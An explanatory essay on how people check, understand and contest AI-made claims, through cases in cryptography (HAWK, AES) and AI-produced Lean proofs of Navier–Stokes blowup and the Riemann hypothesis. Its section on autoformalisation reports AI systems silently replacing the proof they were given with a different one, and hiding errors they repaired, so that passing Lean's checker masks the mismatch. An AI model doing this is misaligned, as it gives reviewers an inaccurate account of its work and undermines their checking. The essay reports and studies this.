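# How people check, challenge and understand scientific, engineering and medical claims made by AI

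## Checking, challenging and understanding a machine's claim

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now make kinds of claims that once came only from trained specialists, such as that a theorem is true, that a scan shows a tumour, that a new crystal will be stable, or that an insurer need not pay for a hospital stay. Someone who meets such a claim may want to know whether it is correct, why it is correct, how the system came to make it, or how to object to it. Answering one of these questions often does not help answer the others. Mathematicians, for instance, have accepted some AI results as correct before anyone could explain why they hold.

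Verification here means establishing that a claim is correct, whether or not one knows why. Understanding means grasping why the claim is correct, well enough to explain it, adapt it and see where it would fail. An explanation is an account of why a system gave its output, which may not reflect how the system produced it. Contestation is the ability of an affected person or another expert to challenge a claim and have somebody reconsider it.

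A car repair shows the difference between verifying, understanding, explaining and contesting a machine's claim. A car keeps stalling, and the mechanic's diagnostic computer reports that the alternator has stopped charging the battery. The driver can verify this with a voltmeter, without knowing what an alternator is, because a healthy system reads around 14 volts with the engine running and this one reads 12. A retired mechanic on the phone understands how a dead alternator would drain the battery until the engine cut out, but has measured nothing and cannot say whether that happened in this car. The computer's printout, "low voltage on charging circuit", is an explanation, but a corroded sensor wire could have produced the same words. A driver who knows nothing about cars and has no voltmeter can still contest the diagnosis if the garage agrees to look again before starting the repair,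 which some garages refuse to do even when their diagnosis is sound.

### Four ways to check

A person can assess a claim they did not produce by following its reasoning, testing the result in the real world, checking it against an exact specification, or relying on its source's track record.

A reader can check a claim by following its reasoning, as a teacher checks a pupil's long division. This requires written steps, a reader trained to judge them, and enough time. Even then, the reader can miss an error. The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. According to the timeline on the mathematics site Theorem of the Day, Alfred Kempe's proof of it stood from 1879 until Percy Heawood found the flaw in 1890. Many AI systems provide no written reasoning to check. An image classifier, for example, performs millions of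 multiplications without producing an argument that a reader could check.

Testing a claim against the world is less demanding for the checker. It requires ground truth, an independent fact against which to score the claim, such as a biopsy result or a laboratory measurement. But that fact may arrive too late to be useful or cost too much to collect. Sometimes acting on the claim makes the fact impossible to obtain. If doctors treat a patient because a model predicted a stroke, nobody will learn whether the patient would have had one without treatment. A test also provides evidence only about the cases tested.

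A specification is an exact statement of what a design or program must do. Where one exists, a program can often do the checking. In mathematics, for example, the language Lean lets a computer check every step of a formal proof against the exact statement of the theorem. The value of the check then depends on that statement. The cryptographer Matthew Green, on the blog Cryptography Engineering (2026), points out that such proofs are highly sensitive to how the theorem is formulated, and that it often takes a human expert to see whether the formulation is right. Many tasks have no specification, such as advising a frightened patient, where nobody has written down exactly what counts as good advice.

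Most people usually fall back on the source's track record. This works only if someone has checked the source's earlier claims of the same kind by one of the other methods. A track record is a poor guide to a newly released model, or to an old model on a new kind of question, and relying on it invites automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when one's own judgement or the evidence should have overruled it. Even so, whole fields rely on track records. No one can guarantee that a cipher is secure, so cryptographers become confident in it after enough people have tried and failed to break it over enough time, Quanta Magazine (2022) reported.

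### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a method for digital signatures, which let a computer confirm that a message or website comes from its apparent source. Its designers meant it to withstand future quantum computers. It was a candidate in a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. The design starts from a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space with many dimensions, and disguises it with a transformation. Roughly, the public key describes the disguised lattice and the secret key reverses the disguise. An attacker has to recognise that two lattices are the same shape seen from different angles, and no fast method for doing this is known.

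On July 28, 2026, the AI company Anthropic published an attack on a lattice-based cryptographic scheme. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that a team of agents running on its model Claude Mythos Preview found, developed and tested the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000 in computing charges. The researcher in charge was not an expert in lattice cryptography and mostly gave project-management advice. Two cryptographers, Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles, had already shown that an attacker who knew a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice could recover the key by solving a problem of about half the size, but they had not shown that an attacker could find such a symmetry. Mythos found one, along with a way to compute it from the public key.

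*HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) gives the mathematics of the attack and estimates the work needed to recover a key. That estimate falls from 2^150 operations to 2^108 for HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions proposed for real use, and from 2^288 to 2^182 for HAWK-1024. Both are still far beyond any computer, but the new method can break HAWK-256, a miniature version that the designers published as a target for attackers.

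The claimed attack on HAWK-256 is easy to check because Anthropic released a program that carries it out. The program takes a public key and produces a working substitute for the secret key in an expected three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. It then signs a message with the substitute and submits the signature to NIST's reference software, according to the security news site The Hacker News (2026). If the software accepts the signature, the attack works. A sceptic can repeat the test with a new key without following the argument behind the attack.

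The run tests the attack only on the miniature, because the released code doesn't handle the full-size versions. The figures for those rest on the mathematics, which the HAWK team had to read and check. The team withdrew the scheme on July 29 after confirming that the attack roughly halves the size of the hard problem an attacker must solve. Larger keys would have restored the security but made HAWK too inefficient to compete. The one-day gap makes the checking look faster than it was, because Anthropic had sent the attack to the designers in June. Outsiders may have been quicker. Qtonic Quantum (2026), a security vendor's newsletter, reports that a cryptographer on NIST's public mailing list independently confirmed the result within about five hours.

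An earlier paper on the same scheme was harder to check. In June, Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026) posted an attack on HAWK. By early July they had added a note saying that their claim about the attack's running time was mistaken, because they had left a large class of objects out of a count, and that the main algorithm appeared to be much slower than they had thought. A claim about how running time grows with key size covers every size, so testing a few small keys cannot settle it, and someone has to check the counting.

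HAWK's designers also understood the attack fairly quickly. Van Gent says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that only one modest step had been missing. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, says that three or four earlier attacks had come very close and that a human reached similar results later the same week. He also disputed the broader interpretation of the result, saying that the design was less secure than hoped but that neither HAWK nor the mathematics under it had collapsed. In this case, people successfully verified, understood and challenged the machine's claim. HAWK's designers were among the few people in the world equipped to do all three, they had weeks of private notice, and the machine had completed a line of thought that was already theirs.

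### What checking costs

Some claims are far easier to check than to produce. In September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI start-up Cognition, posted a 130-digit number online and announced that it divides RSA-260, a 260-digit number that had not been factored since a code-breaking challenge published it in the 1990s. One division confirms this. Lu at first said he had used "good old paper and pencil", so anyone could verify the answer but nobody outside knew how he had got it, as Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* noted. His method became known days later. According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026), it was a known algorithm run with heavily optimised code that AI coding agents had helped to write, and it used about 4,900 days of graphics-processor time, worth about $414,000.

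Anthropic's July 28 release also included a result that, by contrast, took longer to check than to find. Mythos sped up the best known attack on a weakened version of AES, the cipher that protects most of the world's encrypted data, by a factor of 200 to 800. The weakened version has seven rounds of scrambling, while the real cipher has at least ten. The attack requires the victim to encrypt about 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing, so it can't be run in practice, and the speed-up exists only as an analysis on paper. The researchers tested the whole method on a toy cipher with a 24-bit key and measured parts of it on the real one. Mythos took about a week to find the method, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. They were not cryptographers, and specialists would presumably have been faster, but Green, a cryptographer, still thought it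 unclear how real the speed-up was.

The two attacks cost about the same to find, so difficulty of discovery does not explain the gap. How hard a claim is to check depends on whether it comes with something anyone can test. Anyone can check a claimed factor of a number by dividing by it, or a stolen key by signing a message with it. Claims such as "This method is 200 times faster" and "no patient in this group will be harmed" come with nothing to test, so the checker has to rebuild the case for them.

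Ordinary scientific papers mostly take a lot of work to check. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that the labour of producing a plausible paper used to work as a rough filter, which AI has weakened without making papers comparably easier to check. An author works out the structure of an argument once, or lets an AI system skip that work, but every reader who wants to check the argument must reconstruct its structure from prose. Better AI will also help with checking, but Ma doubts that this is enough, because an improved generator lets one person produce many more papers, each of which still needs its own check.

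People who make a claim can take on more of the work of checking it. According to Qtonic Quantum, within hours of the HAWK post, people on the NIST mailing list were asking that AI-assisted attacks come with machine-checkable proofs or working demonstrations on small targets. That is a sensible rule for cryptography, but it is harder to see what the equivalent would be for a diagnosis.

### Results that no person has followed

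Relying on other people's reasons is not new, and the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that it is usually rational. On his account, B can have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons for a claim, even if B cannot follow A's reasons. B can check A only by asking other experts, and then depends on them too. Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how a given number in it had been reached. He concluded that either a person can know something without having the evidence or fully understanding it, or only the community as a whole knows it.

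On Hardwig's account, laypeople are poorly placed to challenge experts. A layperson's objection may be devastating, but only people with the expert's training can judge whether it is. Hardwig makes an important exception for experts who have a stake in the outcome or are acting in bad faith, to whom it can be reasonable not to defer. This exception is relevant when the claim is a company's announcement about its own model.

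Hardwig also held that a chain of trust must end with somebody who has the evidence. A computer proof had already put that in doubt. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem by reducing it to more than a thousand map fragments and having a computer work through them. They wrote that the computations made the proof longer than mathematicians had traditionally accepted. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that no mathematician could survey the proof (read it through and take it in), so accepting it meant trusting something like an experiment. According to a summary on the website Missing Chapters, the proof had brought a new, empirical kind of knowledge into mathematics.

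One reply is that surveyable proofs need trust too, since Kempe's was surveyable and wrong. By 2005 mathematicians had also simplified Appel and Haken's proof and written it in a formal language that a program could check, which settled most doubts about its correctness. This work did less to help people understand the theorem. Thomas, in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, described it as "not yet fully understood" more than twenty years after Appel and Haken's proof.

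Writing about computer simulations in the 2000s, the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all the steps that bear on whether its result is justified. Study can remove some opacity, but Humphreys called it essential when creatures of that person's kind could not remove it with any amount of study. Below, opacity means that no person can follow all the steps that led to a result.

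It is still unclear whether people's ability to check AI claims will keep pace as the systems improve, and whether understanding will fall behind even where checking succeeds. The evidence so far is mixed. AI systems can produce many claims that are easy to check, complete with formal proofs and programs that run. Yet Anthropic's researchers say that verifying Claude's results took up the vast majority of their time over several months, and they expect the same bottleneck across academic cryptography. *The Socratic PAUSE* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) uses the term "verification debt" for the checks still outstanding on AI contributions that people have already begun to build on. It also describes some 17 million lines of Lean code released as a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Independent researchers reported that the code compiled within hours, but they expect that understanding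 it will take years. Compiling confirms only that the conclusion follows from the formal statement and its definitions, and mathematicians still have to judge whether these capture the intended problem. Patients and policyholders have no such proof to run, so they depend on a track record that somebody else put together, if anybody did, and on whether a person will hear their objections.

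## The Navier–Stokes proof and what a computer check establishes

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers and weather forecasters use to describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had not known whether, according to the equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's system proved that it can. The system produced a 166-page paper for people to read and a version in Lean for a computer to check. In October, three mathematicians showed that the two contain different proofs.

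### The result and how OpenAI got it

The equations are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u − νΔu + ∇p = f,  ∇ · u = 0.

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point and moment, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (the internal friction that tends to smooth out the motion), and f is any outside force, such as stirring. The second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed. The main theorem of OpenAI's paper, *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, is that for every positive viscosity there is a smooth force, confined to a bounded region, that takes a fluid from rest to unbounded speed by time t = 1, while its kinetic energy stays bounded.

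Any flow that blows up at t = 1 satisfies the equation if f is defined as the value of the left-hand side for that flow. But for almost any flow chosen this way, f also becomes infinite, so the fluid blows up only because an infinitely strong force is pushing it. The hard part is to find a flow in which the separate terms on the left grow without limit but cancel so exactly that their sum, f, stays smooth through t = 1.

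OpenAI's flow is a vortex that gets thinner and faster. If τ is the time left before the blowup and h is a fixed number below 1/100, the radius of the core shrinks like τ^(1/2), its height shrinks like τ^(1/2−h), and its speed grows like τ^(−1/2−h). The volume, radius squared times height, therefore shrinks like τ^(3/2−h). Kinetic energy goes as speed squared times volume, or τ^(−1−2h) × τ^(3/2−h) = τ^(1/2−3h), which tends to zero. The speed can become infinite while the energy stays finite because the core contains less and less fluid. In a ring around the core the flow is still out of balance, and an outside force would have to be infinite to hold it together. The paper adds bursts of small oscillations to cancel that imbalance. They grow by drawing energy from the vortex, and they carry momentum to where it is missing.

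According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company started on September 1, after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the prize problems. It ran many copies of an unreleased model as agents, in groups whose members could exchange messages. Some groups tried to prove that solutions always stay smooth, and others looked for a breakdown. About 100 agents first settled a related question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and pooled the groups' most useful ideas. The successful group, with about 10,000 agents running at once, finished on September 5, about 88 hours after the first launch. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable OpenAI model, took another 17 hours to write the Lean version and get it through the checker. OpenAI's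 researchers put the cost of running the agents in the millions of dollars, according to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*.

The rumour turned out to be about Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had proved blowup for the Euler equations with an outside force. OpenAI acknowledged that they had proved this first. It said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen their work, though it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

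The 17 hours may be as remarkable as the 88. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, recalls a 2005 estimate that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook takes a person a 40-hour week. If a page of research takes 20 times as long, 166 pages would take 132,800 hours. The comparison assumes the 17 hours were spent translating those 166 pages.

### How Lean checks a proof

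In Lean, a statement is a type, a category to which objects can belong. Whole numbers form a type, and 7 belongs to it. The statement that the sum of two even numbers is even is also a type, and the objects that belong to it are its proofs. To prove a theorem in Lean, a person first writes the statement and then constructs one object of that type, called a proof term.

In the even-number example, the proof term is a small function. It takes a number k with evidence that a = 2k and a number m with evidence that b = 2m, and returns k + m with evidence that a + b = 2(k + m). Checking the proof means checking that this function returns what the statement requires, much as a programming tool can check that a function meant to return a date never returns a name.

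People rarely write proof terms by hand. They write short commands, such as an instruction to do the algebra, and Lean builds the term from them. An AI model can write the commands too, and most of its attempts can be wrong, because a small part of Lean, the kernel, checks every step of the finished term and rejects it if any step does not follow. A reader who trusts the kernel therefore does not have to trust the model that wrote the proof or the software that assembled it.

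The kernel is a program too, and Lean has had bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages because a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the Lean community checked a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November with Lean's own kernel, a kernel called nanoda written in Rust, and another checker called con-leche. A false proof could have passed only if each of the three had an unnoticed bug that let it through.

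A Lean file can compile without containing a complete proof. An author can type "sorry" in place of an unproved step, and Lean will compile the file with a warning, which lets people build a long proof in pieces. An author can also declare an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof, so somebody could declare the Navier–Stokes blowup as an axiom and derive the theorem from it in one line.

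The command "#print axioms" exposes both of these. It lists every unproved statement on which a theorem depends, and a leftover "sorry" appears as "sorryAx". Most mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, one lets a proof pick an element from any non-empty collection, and one lets a proof treat equivalent objects as equal once they are grouped together. *Leray–Hopf weak existence in Lean*, a formalisation of a 1934 theorem that the Navier–Stokes equations always have solutions in a looser sense, lists exactly these three and no "sorryAx". Such checks matter more now that anyone can ask a chatbot for Lean code. In December 2025, Rute (2025) started a discussion among Lean users, *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, partly because hobbyists and cranks had begun to offer Lean files as evidence.

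### What a person still has to check

Somebody still has to compare the formal statement with the intended theorem, because one missing condition can ruin the result. If the formal Navier–Stokes statement had left out the requirement that the force be smooth, almost any flow that blows up would have satisfied it, with the force defined as whatever balances the equations, and the kernel would have accepted the proof.

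OpenAI's code proves the right statement. According to the notes in *NavierStokesAndEuler*, OpenAI's online repository of the Lean files, the formal theorems are alternatives C and D of the Clay Institute's official problem, which describe a breakdown in infinite space and in a space that repeats periodically. The notes also point to instructions for Comparator, a tool that tests whether a Lean file proves exactly the theorem in a separate reference file. With this tool, a person has to read only the short reference file to check the statement.

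Mathematicians have argued instead about whether the official problem is the right one. Its alternatives A and B concern a fluid with no external force, while C and D allow one, and many people had the unforced case in mind. The journalist Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, described the result as eligible for the prize only through "a controversial loophole". No proof checker could have settled this dispute, because it is about what the Clay Institute meant to ask in 2000.

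When the formal statement is good, the human part of the check can be very short. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*. In July 2026 a colleague sent him a 12-page AI-written counterexample to a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's. Buzzard replied that he didn't read AI-generated informal mathematics and asked for a Lean version. Four hours later he had a file of 1,076 lines, which he checked in less than five minutes. He first scanned it for anything harmful, since Lean is a programming language and a file could delete his hard drive. He then checked that the statement described a counterexample and used only concepts from Mathlib, the community's shared library, so that each word meant what mathematicians mean by it. He also compiled the proof.

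A formal proof can also be complete and still depend on something large that nobody has formalised. That happened with the first big AI result of 2026. In May an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. According to Mentat's *The redemption proof*, OpenAI gave the argument to nine mathematicians. One of them was Thomas Bloom, who keeps the main archive of Erdős's problems. Seven months earlier, Bloom had pointed out that ten solutions OpenAI announced were already in the literature. This time he put his name to a paper verifying the result.

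Within a week of hearing of the result, Buzzard learned that a company called Logical Intelligence had translated the whole AI-written paper into Lean. He looked at the code with a colleague, Thomas Browning. It proved that the counterexample follows from a deep theorem in number theory, whose own proof takes more than 100 pages and did not yet exist in Lean. The formalisation made this condition clear, but a reader who heard only that the result had "passed Lean" would have missed it. On June 26 Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a version that assumed nothing beyond the axioms. A model called Sol had written its 1.2 million lines of code in three weeks. Mathlib, which people wrote over nine years, has 2.3 million lines.

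A proof can also rely on a calculation carried out elsewhere. On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge published a 79-page proof, written with heavy use of AI and accompanied by Lean code, that a fluid can blow up with no outside force. This answers the objection to OpenAI's version. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the strategy is to have a computer build an approximate solution that keeps repeating its own shape at smaller and smaller scales, and then to prove that an exact solution lies close to it. He calls this one of the expected routes to the result.

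In such a proof, the approximate solution is a large set of numbers, and the argument needs a guaranteed bound on how far those numbers are from satisfying the equations. A numerical certificate is a record that lets others confirm the bound. On November 25, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* reported that the team had yet to release the certificate on which its proof depends, according to the team's own online notes. Outsiders need it to repeat the whole check. At that point, nobody outside the team had reported comparing the formal statement with the official problem.

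### A paper and its code that do not match

*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) tested whether the Lean code that OpenAI released with its Navier–Stokes paper shows that the paper's proof is correct, and found that it does not. The study concerns autoformalisation, in which AI translates ordinary mathematical text into a formal language such as Lean. The term covers two tasks of very different difficulty. In the easier one, someone has already translated the theorem's statement correctly, and the AI has to produce any Lean proof that the kernel accepts, using the written proof as a guide. In the harder one, the AI has to translate every definition, lemma and argument without changing its meaning.

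A school-level example shows the difference between these. For x ≥ −1, the expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative. The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a "proof" based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the original expression equals 1 and the factorised one equals −1. They asked the model to write the argument in Lean. It returned a proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. The theorem now has a formal proof, but Lean's acceptance does not reveal that the argument the user submitted is wrong.

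The same thing can happen to a correct argument. In another test, the researchers gave the model a valid proof of a fact about symmetric matrices, and it returned a different valid proof that did not use the change of coordinates central to the original.

The clearest mismatch between OpenAI's paper and the Lean proof is in Lemma 8.6. The lemma takes a smooth function F on a torus (a square whose opposite edges are joined) and solves for the function whose derivative in one fixed direction is F. It also bounds how rough the solution can be in terms of how rough F is. Bounding m derivatives of the solution requires m + 4 derivatives of F in the paper, but m + 5 in the closest Lean theorem.

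The number comes from splitting F into waves, each with a frequency of size |k|. Each derivative of F known to be under control makes its high-frequency waves smaller by a factor of |k|. Each derivative wanted of the solution makes them larger by the same factor, and undoing the differentiation can multiply them by |k| once more. With m + 4 derivatives of F, the waves of the solution shrink like |k|^(m + 1 − (m + 4)) = |k|^(−3), which in two dimensions is fast enough for the sum over all frequencies to be finite. The Lean proof uses an auxiliary result that requires |k|^(−4), so it needs one more derivative.

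By this count four derivatives are enough, and the written lemma looks sound. The Lean code doesn't confirm it, because it proves only a weaker lemma. The formal proof needed only the weaker one, since F has derivatives of every order.

There is a more substantial mismatch two chapters later. To show that no smooth solution with the same force can continue past the blowup, the paper has to show that any other well-behaved solution agrees with the one it constructed. One step bounds an integral involving the pressure. The paper's bound uses only the local size of the difference between the two velocities, while the Lean bound also involves how steeply that difference varies, and the paper's own inequalities cannot convert one bound into the other. The paper cites a published theorem about Riesz transforms, a family of operators, while the Lean proof uses an easier fact about them. A Lean proof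 can use a published theorem only if somebody has formalised it, which may be why the model found a different argument.

Bastounis and colleagues trace such substitutions to the way these systems work. The AI starts with a correct formal statement and a written proof, then drafts a Lean proof and revises it until Lean accepts it. The only test is whether the final version proves the statement, so a draft can pass even if it repairs a mistake in the written proof without saying so, or discards that proof entirely. If the written proof is wrong, this test rewards the AI for finding a different one.

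The researchers found the mismatch only after two weeks of detailed checking, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*. Once they knew where to look, GPT-6 Astra confirmed each discrepancy in a little over three minutes. The researchers expect more discrepancies, and think it very likely that OpenAI's Euler paper and code also differ.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. Hansen told reporters the same, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI confirmed the discrepancy and replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. That reply is fair as far as the theorem goes, because a theorem needs only one proof and a computer has checked every step of one for Navier–Stokes. But it does not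 help readers of the 166-page paper. Most mathematicians will study the paper rather than the code and will want to reuse its lemmas, so each lemma needs the same scrutiny as one in any other new paper. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians were still finding the text very hard to read in late September.

### Why no program can promise a faithful translation

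Bastounis and colleagues also prove a general result, which begins with a definition that looks harmless. A textbook gives an equation that depends on n, and defines n as the smallest natural number for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the statement makes sense only if such an n exists. If the equation is x + y = n, it always has the solution x = n and y = 0, so there is no such n and r is undefined. Lean still accepts a translation of the statement, because its function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. The code silently takes n = 0 and r = 1, and proves an identity about a number that the textbook never defined.

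A faithful translator would have to notice this and refuse to translate. The theorem is that when the equations have nine or more unknowns besides n, no algorithm can always tell whether n exists. This holds even for an algorithm with access to a device that solves the halting problem, the unsolvable task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. More elaborate definitions of the same kind lead to even harder questions. The researchers conclude that a translator that always gives either a faithful translation or a correct refusal would have to solve problems beyond any fixed level of difficulty.

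This rules out a perfect translator for every possible text, but not a good translation of any particular one. Programmers can prove that particular programs stop despite the halting problem, and nobody has a universal method for translating mathematics by hand either. The theorem also doesn't apply to a system that may answer "I don't know". The textbook example may not need a refusal, since a careful translator could write "if n exists, then" in front of the remark. The mismatches in OpenAI's paper have nothing to do with unsolvable problems. The AI was free to look for another proof, and it found one.

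A failure at Meta is a better practical reason for worry. In the spring of 2026 the company announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Lean users then read some of it. Jack McCarthy examined a book in which Meta had counted 56% of the target statements as formalised, and could not find a single formalised statement without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry and found that the project had proved only what was already in Mathlib. All the code had compiled. Meta had also tested whether the translations were faithful, but had left that test mostly to other AI systems.

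### Checking the written argument

Mathematicians fully checked the written argument for the unit-distance result, and a computer check followed, so by the end of June both the theorem and the text had support. For Navier–Stokes, the computer check came first. OpenAI had the Lean proof on September 6, within a day of the written one, and published both two days later, before outside mathematicians had worked through the text.

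Formalisation can also help check the text when the tool follows it closely. For his project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard had two AI models write an account of a classical theory from the original papers. He read it and noticed nothing wrong. He then gave it to an autoformalisation tool from a group called Logos, which reported that one of the claims was false and supplied an explicit counterexample. The account had described a standard construction incorrectly, and Buzzard corrected it. A tool told only to prove the final theorem might have worked around the error, as GPT-6 Astra did with the bad factorisation. Buzzard said at a Royal Society meeting in October that the AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

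## The Riemann hypothesis and Yang–Mills proofs, certified before they were understood

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with no readable version, whereas OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof had come with 166 pages that mathematicians could try to read. Alpöge posted a four-page note on his personal website with a link to about 17 million lines of Lean code. In a footnote, he wrote that he was not yet expert in the parts that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had worked out. The next day, the organisations behind Lean declared the proof correct.

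### The problem and the argument

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and mathematicians have formulas for estimating how many lie below a given number. There are 78,498 primes up to one million, and one of Gauss's formulas predicts about 78,627 (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*). The Riemann hypothesis concerns how large the gap between the actual and predicted counts can become.

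In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the error to the zeta function. For s greater than 1, this function is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, and mathematicians can extend it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. Each zero, a point where the function equals zero, adds a ripple to the error. If the zero has real part β, the ripple grows roughly like x^β, where x is how far one has counted. Riemann's hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter here have real part exactly 1/2, which would mean the error grows only about as fast as √x. For x = 10^20, that is about 10^10. A single zero with real part 0.9 could push the error towards 10^18.

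Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. That statement is about the number of points on a curve in a finite number system, such as arithmetic on a clock with a prime number of hours. Stepanov built a polynomial that is zero many times over at each of these points, just as (x − 2)³ is zero three times over at x = 2. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats. If each of N points is a zero m times over, then N × m is at most D, so N is at most D/m, and a larger m gives a tighter bound.

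You can show that a zero repeats by checking that the polynomial's derivatives are zero there too. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so the method does not carry over directly. Alpöge instead uses a chain of theta lifts, each of which turns one highly symmetric function into another with a different group of symmetries. Each lift stands in for one repetition of a zero. Claude's main contribution was the length of the chain. For a sum over primes up to X, it suggested √X lifts, or about a thousand when X is a million. In the announcement, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge presents this as the line that would make fellow mathematicians fall out of their chairs.

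Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, later set out the core argument in 15 steps. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, one of the central ideas is to construct objects that are highly divisible but cannot be large. These properties conflict. Among ordinary numbers, for example, a whole number between 1 and a million cannot be divisible by all of 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19, because their product is 9,699,690. A limit on a number's size therefore limits which primes can divide it, and such a bound can lead to one on how many primes there are.

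### Releasing a proof before understanding it

Alpöge and an internal version of Claude worked on the problem from October 6 to November 16. He chose the approach and steered the work towards a situation resembling a simpler one he understood. Near the end, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me". He said he had released only code because a written version would be unreadable, and described a machine-written draft of more than 250,000 pages. Three days later he said the page count was a joke, according to HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*. He promised to write the argument up properly.

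The outside check took a day, though Hindustan Times had expected it to take weeks. It was quick partly because the hardest part for people, comparing the formal statement with the real problem, was already mostly done. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* explains that Mathlib, the shared Lean library, contains a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had reviewed. The outside reviewers first confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that version. They also compiled all 175,187 files and found no extra assumptions, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. The Lean Focused Research Organization, the non-profit that develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative wrote in a joint statement that they had "full confidence" in the proof.

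Brian Conrad of Stanford University told The New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof one did not fully understand. Conrad had supervised the doctorate of the author of a competing proof, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome who had worked on the hypothesis for almost 12 years without AI and released an incomplete 940-page draft the same day. Conrad called that draft credible and without major gaps, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, while Masullo said it was in no state to submit. But Conrad was not the only critic. Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal told Nature that Alpöge's release was "garbled" and that Alpöge should have prepared an intelligible account first, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

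Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, defended the release, although he tells his students that the goal is understanding, not racing to prove things "by button pressing". According to Hindustan Times, he borrowed the mathematician Daniel Litt's image of a library that holds every possible book. Calegari argued that Alpöge found the book containing the proof and took it off the shelf, and never presented himself as its author in the usual way. Calegari added that mathematicians could now start work on the hypothesis.

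Conrad and Granville think that whoever announces a proof owes its readers an explanation. Calegari thinks a certified proof is useful raw material for others, as long as whoever found it is honest about what it is. Alpöge was honest about it, writing that his summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense" and later that the code compiles but "is full of garbage".

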